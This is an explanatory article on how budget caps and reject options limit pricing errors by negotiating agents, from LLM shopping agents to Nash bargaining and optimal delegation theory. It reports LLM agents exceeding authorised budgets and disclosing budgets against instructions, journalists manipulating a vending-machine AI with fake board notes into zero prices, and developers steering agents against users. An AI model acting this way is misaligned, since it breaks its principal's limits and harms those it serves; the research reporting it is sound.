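# Budget caps and the right to refuse: limiting the cost of errors by agents that negotiate for buyers and sellers

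## Deals made by agents, and the two ways to get the price wrong

A negotiating agent is a person or program that makes or accepts offers for somebody else, whom economists call the principal. The principal might be a house buyer who hires a broker or a firm that employs a purchasing manager. In the past few years, programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have begun to act as negotiating agents. The retailer Walmart uses them to settle minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). Individuals have used them too. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 employees of the AI company let copies of its model Claude buy and sell their belongings, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without checking with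 their principals first.

An agent that closes a deal without checking can pay too much on a buyer's behalf or accept too little on a seller's. Two limits can contain the damage. A budget cap sets the most the buyer's agent can pay, and a reject option lets the seller's side refuse any offer below a set amount, called the acceptance threshold. How much protection these limits give, and what drawbacks they have, depends on how a bad price affects the buyer and seller. This is easiest to see in a single sale.

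### One sale, four wrong prices

Take a good that is worth 100 to the buyer. If it stays unsold it is worth 20 to the seller, who might use it or find a less keen customer. That 20 is the seller's outside option, the term for what a party has if there is no deal. The buyer's outside option is zero, since without a deal the buyer simply keeps the money. A sale moves the good from someone who gets 20 out of it to someone who gets 100, so the gains from trade are 80, whatever the price. The price only settles who gets them. At 60 each side ends up 40 better off than without a deal, and 60 will serve as the target price, the price on which the two agents would agree if neither made an error. (A tougher seller might have a target of 70. The argument doesn't need the split to be even.)

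Suppose the buyer's agent mistakenly pays 75. The buyer gains 25 instead of 40 and the seller gains 55, so the total gain is still 80. A price of 45 also leaves the total at 80, but shifts gains from the seller to the buyer. The seller gains only 25 but should still accept, because that is better than keeping the good.

At a price of 120, the buyer pays 20 more than the good is worth to them, so they would have been better off with no deal. The two sides' combined gain is still 80, because the seller gains 100 and the good still goes to the person who values it more. An offer of 10 would leave the seller 10 worse off, because the good is worth 20 to them. The seller should refuse, but refusing also loses all 80 of the gains from trade unless the buyer's agent comes back with a better offer.

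Some errors are transfers, which move money between the buyer and seller but cost the pair nothing overall. Others are lost deals, in which no sale happens and the pair loses everything it could have gained. A transfer can still be worse than a lost deal for the party who loses money. The buyer who pays 120, for example, would have preferred no deal.

Transfers and lost deals can also move in opposite directions. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models haggle over a single good. When two copies of Grok 4.7 were told only whether some price would suit both, they reached a deal in 80% of cases and split the gains fairly evenly. When each was also told the other's exact figure, they always reached a deal, but the splits became very lopsided. On a scale where 1 is an even split, the average among completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Judged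 by joint gains alone, this change would be an improvement, because the total gains from a deal did not depend on its price.

Transfers are easy to overlook, even for the people who lose money in them. Anthropic ran its market four times, and in two of the runs each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4, the midpoint, meant fair. People with Haiku also closed about two fewer deals each. Some of the missing deals were presumably lost deals in the sense used here, though nobody knows what they would have been worth.

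Real negotiations can also waste gains by taking too long. The agents in Liang and Xu's experiments bargained over quantity as well as payment, and a deal lost value with every round. They agreed 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The delay lost 21 to 34% of the best possible total, depending on how fast Liang and Xu assumed the value would shrink. In the 100/20 sale, no value is lost to delay because a deal happens at once or not at all.

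### What a cap does to an offer of 120

If a buyer's agent with a budget cap of 100 tries to offer 120, the result depends on how the cap works. A truncating limit changes a price outside the limit to the nearest permitted price and lets the deal go ahead, so the seller receives an offer of 100 and accepts it. A blocking limit cancels the deal. A payment card with a limit of 100 is a blocking limit, because the bank declines a charge of 120 rather than paying 100 of it. Code that replaces any outgoing offer above 100 with an offer of 100 is a truncating limit.

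With the cap at 100, the buyer gains nothing either way, while the seller gains 80 under truncation and nothing under blocking. With the cap at 80, the buyer also does better under truncation, which gives the buyer 20 and the seller 60, while blocking still gives both nothing. Truncation looks better overall, but it works only when the buyer's side names the price. If the seller's agent demands 120 and won't accept less, the cap can only stop the sale.

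The reject option can only block a deal, so a seller can turn down an offer of 10 but can't raise it to 20. Its effect therefore depends heavily on the threshold, the lowest price the seller will accept. A threshold of 20 blocks only offers that would leave the seller worse off. If the seller sets it at 60 to get the full target price, it also blocks the offer of 45, which destroys gains of 80 to avoid a transfer of 15.

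Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, treats the agents on both sides as delegates under limits of this sort, such as a buyer's spending cap or minimum gain, or a seller's restrictions on discounts. Xie finds that two agents can apply the same rule for a fair split and still fail to trade because they start from different estimates of value. In the 100/20 sale, if the seller's agent estimates that the good is worth 140 to the buyer, it will calculate an even split at a price of 80, while the buyer's agent will calculate 60. If each holds to its price, there is no sale, even though neither has broken a rule.

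All this assumes that agents stay within their limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instructed buyers' agents to reject any deal over budget and sellers' agents to reject any deal below the wholesale cost, but some agents accepted such deals anyway. In one example from the study, given in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone agreed to pay $900. A true budget cap is one that the agent cannot exceed, whatever it decides. Stronger models may have less need for such a cap. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group in none. But nobody in those tests tried to trick the models with forged documents.

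### Random error, bias and manipulation

Whether an agent's pricing errors even out depends on their cause. Random error scatters offers around the target, so an agent aiming for 60 might offer 45 today and 75 next week. A firm that makes hundreds of purchases can ignore these overpayments and underpayments because they roughly cancel. But if an offer of 10 ends one sale, an offer of 110 in the next doesn't recover the lost deal.

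Bias is a consistent error in one direction, as when an agent pays 75 every time. The buyer then loses 15 on each purchase, and a cap of 100 has no effect. If the principal knows about the bias and it stays the same, the principal can correct it by telling the agent to aim at 45, but Anthropic's participants mostly lacked that knowledge.

Language models make both kinds of error, those that stay the same between runs and those that vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same question at least 30 times and measured the two separately. The longer a model reasoned, or the more steps it took, the larger the share of its error that varied. The tasks were exam questions, programming and safety questions. None involved bargaining, and the models date from 2025, so the result supports the distinction but doesn't show how far off a price is likely to be.

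There is more direct evidence of bias in bargaining itself. Liang and Xu gave models from three companies the same instructions and let each model bargain against a copy of itself. Buyers got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, though the Qwen results ranged from 53% to 91%. With the gains of 80 in the example, these averages would mean prices of 68, 60 and 44. An even split was not the theoretical target in that game, so the differences between companies are more informative than how far any one company was from 50%. Developers may also deliberately steer an agent to favour them over its user, and according to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), nothing currently requires them to disclose the conflict of interest.

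Manipulation is error that the other side induces. Erdogan and colleagues describe a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would pay $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs to know the $1,000 limit so that it can walk away from higher prices, but a seller who learns the limit can push the price up to it. Zhu and colleagues found that sellers' agents asked about the budget early on, and many buyers' agents revealed it despite instructions to withhold it unless necessary. The sellers' agents then asked for the full budget, even when it was above the list price. In the 100/20 sale, this would raise the price to 100, which respects the cap but leaves the buyer with no gain. Even without such questions, buyers' agents with generous budgets settled sooner and won smaller discounts, so knowing the cap can itself bias an agent.

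Agents' errors can hurt sellers too. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal twice persuaded an AI agent that ran a vending machine in their newsroom to cut all its prices to zero, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They first appealed to its "communist roots", and later produced fake notes of a board meeting. A reject option would have stopped those giveaways only if the threshold were outside the agent's control, since the journalists had convinced the agent to charge nothing.

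### The four sales added up

Suppose the four wrong prices occur in four separate sales. The possible gain is 80 per sale, or 320 in total. The cap is 100, and the seller refuses anything below 20.

| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits, every offer accepted | 150 | 170 | 320 |
| Truncating cap and reject option | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Blocking cap and reject option | 80 | 80 | 160 |

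The parties gain the full 320 only when there are no limits. In a sale like this one, where a deal at any price creates the same total, a limit can only reduce the joint gains or leave them unchanged. Over these four sales even the buyer does better without limits, because the seller's refusal takes away a bargain worth 90 and the cap saves only 20. The limits do ensure that neither party comes out of any sale worse off than if it had not taken place. Without them, the next mistake might be a price of 500, and a principal who fears that may not use an agent at all, which would leave no gains to divide.

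The four prices were hand-picked, so they don't show how much of the gain of 80 the two parties still realise on average as their agents' errors grow, or who gets it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor and an investor whose agents bargain inside sealed hardware. It concludes that a budget cap and a reject option preserve most of the gains even when error rates are high, but this conclusion has to be tested against the model's assumptions.

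## Bargaining when offers carry random errors, from 1953

The mathematician John Nash published work between 1950 and 1953 that gives a formal basis for the even split behind the target price of 60. He also introduced random disturbance into bargaining theory, using a little uncertainty to work out which price two bargainers who make no errors would reach. Economists later modeled errors in the offers themselves, and used these models to work out what a principal should tell an agent to bid when the agent's bids are known to miss their target.

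### Why the gains might split evenly

Nash wrote up the basic result as an undergraduate, for an elective course in international economics, without knowing that game theory existed, according to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two parties' utilities (how much they value the outcome) under the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if there is no deal. If both parties in the 100/20 sale care only about money, the product at a price of p is (p − 20) × (100 − p). That comes to 1,600 at a price of 60, 1,375 at 45 or 75, and zero at 20 or 100.

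Nash showed that only the product rule meets four requirements. No other agreement should be better for both parties. The result should not depend on the scale used to measure each party's utility. Removing agreements the parties would not have chosen should not change the result. Parties in identical positions should get identical gains. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that the first and fourth requirements, efficiency and equal treatment, are enough when two people with the same preferences divide a sum of money. The other two matter when preferences differ. Suppose the seller is cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of the money gained. The product is then largest at a price of about 47, so the seller gets only a third of the gains.

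Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) assumes that bargainers are rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, so equal treatment suits them. Without the requirement of equal treatment, there is a family of solutions, each of which maximises the seller's gain raised to a power α times the buyer's gain raised to the power 1 − α. When both care only about money, α is the seller's share of the combined gain. The tougher seller with a target of 70 has an α of 0.625.

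### A game with too many answers

The four requirements do not describe how the parties negotiate, so Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, added a second derivation based on a game that two bargainers might actually play. In this demand game, the seller names a price to receive and the buyer names a price to pay, each without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the demands are compatible and each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise there is no deal.

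Suppose both name 60 in the 100/20 sale. A seller who asked 61 would lose the sale, and one who asked 59 would get 1 less, so the seller can't do better than 60, and neither can the buyer. This makes the pair of bids a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Unfortunately, the same argument works for every price from 20 to 100. A failed sale in which the seller asks 100 and the buyer offers 20 is also an equilibrium, because neither can make the sale happen without giving up its entire gain.

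Rasmusen also describes equilibria in which the parties randomise. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and each demands 70 four times in seven and 30 otherwise. Neither can do better on average by changing its demands, but about a third of their deals fail because both demand 70, even though neither has made an error.

Nash dealt with the problem of too many equilibria by making the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands gradual. Compatible demands still always lead to a deal, and demands that together are slightly too high now have some chance of one. That chance falls rapidly towards zero as the excess grows. If h is the chance of a deal, a party that demands a gain of x can expect x × h on average, so a larger demand raises x but lowers h.

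This pushes unequal splits toward equal ones. Suppose that, near the point where the demands just fit, asking for one more unit lowers the chance of a deal by 2.5 percentage points. At a price of 60, the seller stands to gain 40, so the extra unit adds 1 but the added risk takes away 2.5% of 40, which is also 1. At a price of 75, the seller stands to gain 55 and the added risk takes away about 1.4, so the seller should ask for less. The buyer, who stands to gain only 25, loses about 0.6 by asking for one more unit and should ask for more. Both are satisfied with their demands only when their gains are equal.

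For the general case, *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) builds on a short argument by the game theorist Eric van Damme. The argument uses the pair of demands that maximizes x₁ × x₂ × h. With x₂ fixed, no other x₁ makes x₁ × h larger, so x₁ is the first party's best reply. The same holds for x₂, so the pair is an equilibrium of the blurred game. As the blur shrinks, h approaches 1 for compatible demands and 0 for all others, and the pair approaches the compatible demands with the largest product, which is the Nash bargaining solution. For a suitable choice of h, this pair is also the only equilibrium, so no other split can be the limit of equilibria under every blur of this kind.

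In a 1957 textbook, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted the mathematics of Nash's argument but wrote, as Duman and Trockel quote them, "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel themselves object that the even split comes from the form of the blur. Nash multiplied both parties' demands by the same h. When Duman and Trockel instead multiply them by different powers of h, the same argument leads to an unequal split. By choosing the powers, they can single out any division in which both sides get something.

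Real bargainers could differ in this way if one of them knew less about what to expect. *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty* (Andersson, Argenton and Weibull, 2010) models parties who make no errors but are unsure what the other will demand. They split evenly if they are equally unsure, but a party that is less sure than the other has to leave a larger margin in its demand and gets less. In one example, both parties have bell-shaped beliefs but one party's are three times as wide, and that party's share shrinks to nothing as the uncertainty fades. Random disturbance therefore supports the target of 60 only when it affects both sides alike.

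### Errors in the bids themselves

It is more natural to model an agent's errors as random changes to its offers than as randomness in the rule that decides whether the offers are compatible. Carlsson (1991) took this approach in *A bargaining model where parties make errors*, following a 1987 sketch by the game theorist Ken Binmore. The buyer chooses a bid, the seller chooses an ask, and a random error shifts each one. They trade if the shifted bid is above the shifted ask, at a price between the two. Carlsson concluded that an equilibrium approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the errors shrink to zero.

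Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, argues that Carlsson's derivation is wrong. Errors in Carlsson's model have a limited range. If the limit is 10 either way and the seller asks 40, the shifted ask lies between 30 and 50. A bid of 55 becomes something between 45 and 65, which may beat every possible ask or only some of them. A bid of 35 becomes something between 25 and 45, which may beat none. Van Essen objects that Carlsson used one formula for all these cases, although expected gains have to be calculated differently in each. The ranges also move when a party changes its bid, and Carlsson left this out when calculating how the expected gain responds. In Van Essen's view, these errors put all of Carlsson's results in doubt, including the convergence to the Nash solution.

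How much this matters depends on the distribution of the errors. The single formula for expected gains is still correct if it gives errors outside the range a probability of zero. The formula for the response to a changed bid is less reliable because it depends on the slope of the error's probability density. A uniform error, which is equally likely to take any value in its range, has a flat density, so the formula would imply that the seller's expected gain doesn't depend on the ask, which is false. The formula does hold if the density falls smoothly to zero at both ends of the range, because the terms it leaves out are then zero. The criticism doesn't apply to Binmore's version, because its errors have no limit.

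Carlsson doesn't seem to have replied. The only work that the economics index IDEAS lists as citing *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors* is a survey by Roberto Serrano, listed in two versions. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) compares a new model with Carlsson's but doesn't mention the dispute.

In Carlsson's model, an error changes the demand itself, so a party that meant to demand 50 cents may demand 51, and the other side then pays 51. In Wolitzky's model, one party makes a claim on the surplus, and the other sees the claim imperfectly and accepts or refuses it. A claim of 50 cents may look like 51, but it is still 50. The recipient must refuse claims that look too large, even though in equilibrium it would lose nothing by accepting them, because otherwise the claimant would demand more than the whole surplus. With bell-shaped noise whose standard deviation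 is as large as the surplus, only 38% of claims are accepted.

Wolitzky finds that when the parties take turns making claims, each does better if the other can read its claims clearly. In Andersson and colleagues' setting, by contrast, a party gains when its opponent is less sure what it will demand. Which result applies to software agents depends on where the noise enters. The errors in the 100/20 sale are like Carlsson's, because a buyer whose agent offers 75 by mistake actually pays 75.

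### How much room each side should leave

Van Essen also built a simpler model that avoids the disputed steps. A good is worth S to the buyer and nothing to the seller if unsold, so the surplus is S. The buyer submits a bid b to an intermediary, and the seller submits an ask s. The intermediary misreports each figure by an independent uniform error of up to z in either direction. The good is sold if the reported bid is at least as high as the reported ask. The buyer then pays the reported bid, the seller receives the reported ask, and the intermediary keeps the difference. Van Essen has in mind online markets, where rounding rules or coding mistakes can alter a price. Two separate agents that each misreport their principal's figure by up to z would create the same problem.

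Suppose the surplus is 100 and errors can be as large as 10. Without errors, the seller would ask for 50 and the buyer would bid 50. If they did the same with errors, the reported bid would fall short of the reported ask half the time, and the sale would be lost. To save some of those sales, the seller can ask for less than 50 and the buyer can bid more than 50. That gives each a worse price, so they won't leave so much room between the ask and the bid that a sale is certain. If a sale were certain, the seller could ask for slightly more without losing any sales.

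A bid of b leads to reports spread evenly between b − z and b + z. Raising the bid slightly replaces some of the lowest reports with reports at the top of the range, which are more likely to lead to a deal but leave the buyer with less. The buyer should stop raising its bid when the highest and lowest reports are worth the same on average. With z at 10, the best bid is about 56.3 against an ask of about 43.7. The highest report, 66.3, beats every possible ask and leaves the buyer 33.7. The lowest, 46.3, would leave the buyer 53.7 but leads to a deal only about 63% of the time, so it is also worth about 33.7 on average.

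The seller's problem is the mirror image. When z is less than half the surplus, these equations give the pair of bids at which neither side wants to change:

s + b = S

b − s = 2z(s − z) / (s + z)

Van Essen proves that a sale can happen in only one equilibrium. In the many equilibria without a sale, the seller asks at least S + z, the buyer bids −z or less, and neither can gain by changing only their own offer. As z shrinks to zero, the ask and the bid in the trading equilibrium both approach S/2. The convergence Carlsson sought therefore holds, at least for uniform errors of equal size and parties who care only about money.

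With these offers, no error can make either side lose. When z is 10, the reported ask can't fall below 33.7 and the reported bid can't exceed 66.3. Once z reaches half the surplus, the seller asks exactly z and the buyer bids exactly S − z, so an error can lower the ask to zero or raise the bid to the good's full worth, but no further. At that point the buyer's lowest possible reports never lead to a deal, so the buyer loses nothing by raising the bid to eliminate them, and keeps raising it until the highest possible report would use up the whole gain.

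Van Essen gives no numerical example, so the figures below are computed from the paper's equations for a surplus of 100. The averages count a failed sale as zero.

| Largest error (z) | Seller asks | Buyer bids | Sales that close | Average gain, each principal | Average kept by intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.7 | 56.3 | 93% | 40.2 | 12.7 |
| 25 | 43.3 | 56.7 | 73% | 28.3 | 16.7 |
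| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 4.2 |

With errors of up to 10, each principal gives up about 6 in price compared with a bid of 50, and the share of sales that close rises from 50% to 93%. Each then averages 40.2, compared with 23.3 if both had bid 50. The concessions hardly grow when the errors rise to 25, and they disappear when the errors reach 50. With errors of up to 100, the seller asks for the entire surplus and the buyer offers nothing, so a sale happens only if the errors close a gap of 100.

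The last two columns are hard to apply to other markets because the intermediary keeps the difference between the bid and the ask. If it reports a bid of 60 and an ask of 40, the buyer pays 60, the seller gets 40, and the intermediary keeps the other 20. With errors of up to 10, the principals lose 12.7 per attempted sale to the intermediary and 6.9 to lost deals. In the terms used for the 100/20 sale, the intermediary's income is a transfer, but to a third party. A platform that returned the difference, for instance by setting the price halfway between the two reports, would leave more for the principals. It would also change what they should bid, so the intermediary's income can't simply be added back to their gains.

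Very large errors also put the principals in conflict. With z at 100, each would average 8.3 if both the bid and the ask stayed at 50. That is twice what they get in equilibrium, although each would sometimes trade at a loss. But a seller who expects a bid of 50 can average 14.1 by raising the ask to 100, and the buyer has the same incentive to bid zero. These moves protect each side against losses but prevent deals that the other side wanted.

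So principals can guard against their agents' errors through instructions alone, without a cap or right of refusal, but only if each principal knows how large the errors can be. They lose few deals this way when errors are small, and most deals when errors are as large as the surplus. The buyer in the 2025 model by Stephenson and colleagues also adds a buffer for error.

The guarantee fails if the principals underestimate the largest possible error. Suppose both believe that errors go up to 10, so the seller asks 43.7 and the buyer bids 56.3, but the true limit is 50. About 6% of reported asks are then below zero, and about 6% of reported bids are above 100, the most the good is worth to the buyer. A cap of 100 and an acceptance threshold of zero would prevent a sale at a loss however large the errors were, because they apply to the reported price rather than the principals' instructions.

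## Price limits for delegates with aims of their own, from 1960

The agents in Van Essen's model miss their targets by accident, but other agents miss in a consistent direction because they want something different from their principals. A purchasing manager may enjoy spending the firm's money, and a salesperson may prefer an easy sale at a low price to working harder for a higher one. A price limit can restrain such an agent. It can also change what the other side asks for, which is the effect economists worked out first.

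### A limit the other side can see

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer wants the seller to believe that they will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe a mere claim. Schelling's answer is to make the claim true. The buyer could make a binding bet with a third person and forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Or the buyer could be an agent whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 "but not a cent more" and can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this, and would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, will take the $16,000.

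In the 100/20 sale, a budget cap of 100 only protects the buyer from a loss. A cap of 30 could raise the buyer's gain from 40 to 70, because the seller would still rather sell at 30 than keep the good. The budget in the 2025 model by Stephenson and colleagues also has some value as a commitment. Whether the buyer should reveal the cap depends on how high it is. Tests by Zhu and colleagues suggest that revealing a cap of 100 encourages the seller to ask for 100, whereas a revealed cap of 30 rules out any higher price.

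This tactic works only if the seller can see the limit and the buyer can't lift it. Schelling points out that the seller could try to get around even the bet by offering the third person a small sum to cancel it and threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave that person with nothing to collect. The seller may also have committed to a minimum price, such as $19,000. If the buyer in the 100/20 sale has a fixed cap of 30 and the seller a fixed threshold of 90, they can't agree on a price and lose the entire gain of 80.

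### A minimum price with commission above it

A principal who doesn't know what the other side would accept can easily set a limit that prevents a good deal. The principal may also need to give the agent a reason to work hard. Cai and Cont (2004), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, study a seller who faces both problems. The seller knows only the range of values that buyers might place on the good. The agent meets a buyer, learns the buyer's value and bargains over the price. An agent who works harder wins a larger share of the gains, but the seller can't observe the effort or how burdensome the agent finds it. In this model, a more able agent is one who finds effort less burdensome.

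If the contract had no effect on the buyer's behaviour, the seller could do no better than to pay a fixed fee plus a commission on the whole price. Cai and Cont's seller instead announces a minimum price, z, and pays commission only on the amount above it. The agent earns no commission at z, so the agent and the buyer are really bargaining over the difference between z and the buyer's value, s. If the agent wins a share r of that difference, then

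price = z + r(s − z).

Suppose the seller in the 100/20 sale hires an agent who can win half the difference between the seller's minimum and 100. A minimum of 20 leads to a price of 60, and a minimum of 60 leads to a price of 80. Without the commission, an acceptance threshold of 60 wouldn't raise the price, because it rules out only lower prices and the Nash bargaining solution would still be 60. The commission raises the price because it leaves the agent with nothing to gain from a sale at 60.

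A seller who knew the buyer's value could set the minimum just below it and take nearly all the gains. Cai and Cont's seller has to guess, and loses the sale if the buyer's value is below the minimum. Raising the minimum by 1 adds 1 − r to the price of every sale that still happens, but it also drives away buyers whose value is right at the minimum, each of whom would have paid z. When buyers' values are equally likely to fall anywhere up to a maximum of H, these effects balance at

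z = H(1 − r) / (2 − r).

If the agent has no bargaining power, r is zero and the best minimum is half of H, the same price the seller would post in a shop with no haggling. The best minimum falls as r rises, because a good bargainer would get a high price from most buyers anyway.

A high minimum price leaves less to bargain over, so the agent's effort brings the seller less. Minimum prices and effort are therefore substitutes. An able agent costs little to motivate, so the seller offers a high commission and a low minimum. Motivating a less able agent costs more, so the seller pays a lower commission and relies on a higher minimum, which gives the agent less discretion.

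The seller has another reason to keep that commission low. The seller can't observe an agent's ability, so it offers a choice of contracts, and an able agent could pick the one meant for a less able agent. If that contract paid a high commission, the able agent could earn good money from it with little effort, and the seller would have to pay able agents more to choose the contract meant for them.

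Cai and Cont's 2001 working paper includes a numerical example in which buyers' values range from 10 to 950. The least able agent gets a minimum price of 390 and a commission of 52%. The most able gets a minimum of 365 and keeps everything above it. The seller's average gain is 281, up from 170 with no minimum, and the buyer's is 115, down from 256. About 39% of sales fail, but they account for only 16% of the possible gains because they involve the buyers who value the good least.

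These results assume that effort makes the agent a better bargainer. If effort instead helps the agent find buyers, ability no longer affects the minimum, and every agent in the working paper's example gets the same minimum, 317.

Cai and Cont's real-world example is the American car dealership, where salespeople typically earned 25 to 30% of the amount by which a car's price exceeded the dealer's invoice. The invoice overstated the dealer's cost, because manufacturers refunded part of it once the car sold. Salespeople therefore had no reason to sell at a price between the true cost and the invoice, even though such a sale would have made the dealer money. The practice fits the model, but in 2001 Cai and Cont knew of no empirical study showing that principals use agents to gain this kind of advantage.

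### When the principal can change the limit

Suppose the minimum is 378 and the agent meets a buyer who would pay no more than 370. The seller and the agent would both like to lower the minimum. But if buyers expect this, even one who would pay 800 has a reason to hold out. Cai and Cont assume that the seller never lowers it. They suggest that a seller with many customers might refuse because it wants to protect a reputation for firmness.

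Bester and Sákovics (2001), in *Delegated bargaining and renegotiation*, drop this assumption. The agent in their model can interrupt the talks with the buyer to renegotiate its contract with the seller. Renegotiating takes time, which is costly, so the original contract keeps some of its force. They find that using an agent always benefits the seller if everyone is patient enough. The benefit is smaller in markets where searching for another trading partner is easier.

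Gabrielsen and Roth (2004), in *Delegated bargaining and competition*, summarise this result as showing that the benefit survives as long as renegotiation costs something. In their own model, renegotiation is too expensive to happen. Two competing manufacturers sell through dealers, who will not sell below the wholesale price. The manufacturers raise their wholesale prices because they expect customers to haggle. Customers who learn the wholesale price only when they reach the dealer are worse off than if haggling were impossible.

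If a software agent can get a larger budget from its principal within a second and at almost no cost, its cap can still prevent an unauthorised payment but probably won't persuade a seller to accept less. To persuade the seller, the principal would have to make the cap slow or expensive to raise, which would be a problem if the cap turned out to be too low.

### The best cap for an agent that overpays

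A cap can also help when the other side doesn't know about it, because it stops the agent from overpaying. If the right price were always 60, a cap of 60 would prevent any harm from an agent that tends to pay 75. Setting the cap is harder when the right price varies and only the agent knows it. A low cap then prevents some overpayments but also stops the agent from paying enough for unusually valuable goods.

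Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s under the name "optimal delegation". *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the solution to a standard example. The right price, s, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows s but wants to pay s + b, where b is its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the price paid and s, so without a cap the loss is always b².

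With a cap of c, the agent pays s + b if that is below c, and otherwise pays c. Averaged over all values of s, the principal's loss is

b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3.

The first term comes from purchases on which the agent pays what it wants, and the second from purchases on which the cap holds it back. The derivative of the loss with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. This is the best cap as long as b is no more than one half. It affects purchases whose right price is between 1 − 2b and 1. The average right price in that range equals the cap, so overpayments and underpayments cancel. The cap reduces the expected loss from b² to b² − (4/3)b³.

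| Bias (b) | Best cap | Purchases affected | Loss without cap | Loss with cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 67% |

A cap reduces overpayment only near the top of the range. When b is 0.1, the agent still overpays by the full 0.1 on four purchases out of five. When b is 0.5, the agent pays 0.5 for everything, so the principal gets no benefit from the agent's knowledge.

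The principal also has to know the size of the bias. A cap of 0.9 suits a bias of 0.1. If the bias is really 0.3, that cap still reduces the loss by 30%, compared with 40% for the best cap. Overestimating the bias is worse, since a cap of 0.7 with a bias of only 0.1 raises the loss from 0.0100 with no cap to 0.0153.

Uncertainty can also change the form of the best rule. According to *Random Cap* (2026), a principal who wants the best worst-case guarantee should choose the cap at random, at least when losses are squared and the bias is constant. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who knows the agent's bias but not how likely each price is to be the right one. If the bias is constant, the best rule offers the agent a fixed default and a range of choices with random boundaries, some distance from the default.

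### Why a cap beats more complicated rules

Even when the principal knows the bias and the distribution of right prices, restricting the agent at lower prices too can make the outcome worse. Suppose a rule forbids prices between 0.4 and 0.5. An agent that wants to pay 0.43 will pay 0.4, but one that wants to pay 0.47 will pay 0.5. If all right prices are equally likely, these changes cancel on average, but they make the errors more variable, which raises the squared loss.

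*Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) gives more general conditions under which a cap is the best rule. The agent's bias must be upward and fairly small. Situations that call for high choices must be at least as common as those that call for low ones. Otherwise, forbidding a band of choices could help, because it would push more choices down than up. The principal must also dislike variation at least half as strongly as the agent does, which is always true in the paper's model if the bias is small enough. Under these conditions, the principal gains nothing by letting the agent exceed the cap in return for accepting a wasteful burden, such as extra paperwork.

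Bagwell and Amador apply the theory to US trade negotiations, with Congress as the principal and the president as the agent. They assume that the president cares less than Congress about protecting industries from imports, and so wants to cut tariffs further than Congress does. But the president learns during the talks how much the other country's concessions are likely to be worth. Under these assumptions, the best rule is a cap on tariff cuts. Congress has often set one, at 50% in 1934, 20% for most goods in 1958 and 60% in 1974.

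Some of the laws also included a softer limit called a peril point, the largest tariff cut that a government commission thought an industry could bear without serious harm. The president could go further but had to explain the decision to Congress. In talks in 1961 and 1962, American negotiators didn't match a European offer of 20% cuts, for fear of going past the peril points.

Schelling used American tariff talks to illustrate commitment, since a president whose authority Congress has limited can credibly refuse further concessions. Bagwell and Amador deliberately leave this effect out. The historical record doesn't settle which explanation matters more. American negotiators cut tariffs by an average of 21% in the 1947 Geneva round, when the law allowed 50%, which fits a cap that leaves the agent free most of the time. But in the agreements that followed the 1934 law, a considerable number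 of cuts reached the 50% limit.

### Budgets that cover more than one choice

Purchasing agents often decide how much to buy as well as what to pay. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025) models an organisation whose purchasing division knows how useful a good is but is too willing to spend. Under a fairly standard assumption about how that usefulness varies, the organisation should set a ceiling on the division's expected spending and leave it free below that. A flat limit on the quantity in each deal can do worse, because it may stop the division from offering suppliers the most economical set of contracts. If high-cost suppliers are more common than low-cost ones, the organisation can get the same result by setting a maximum price for each quantity.

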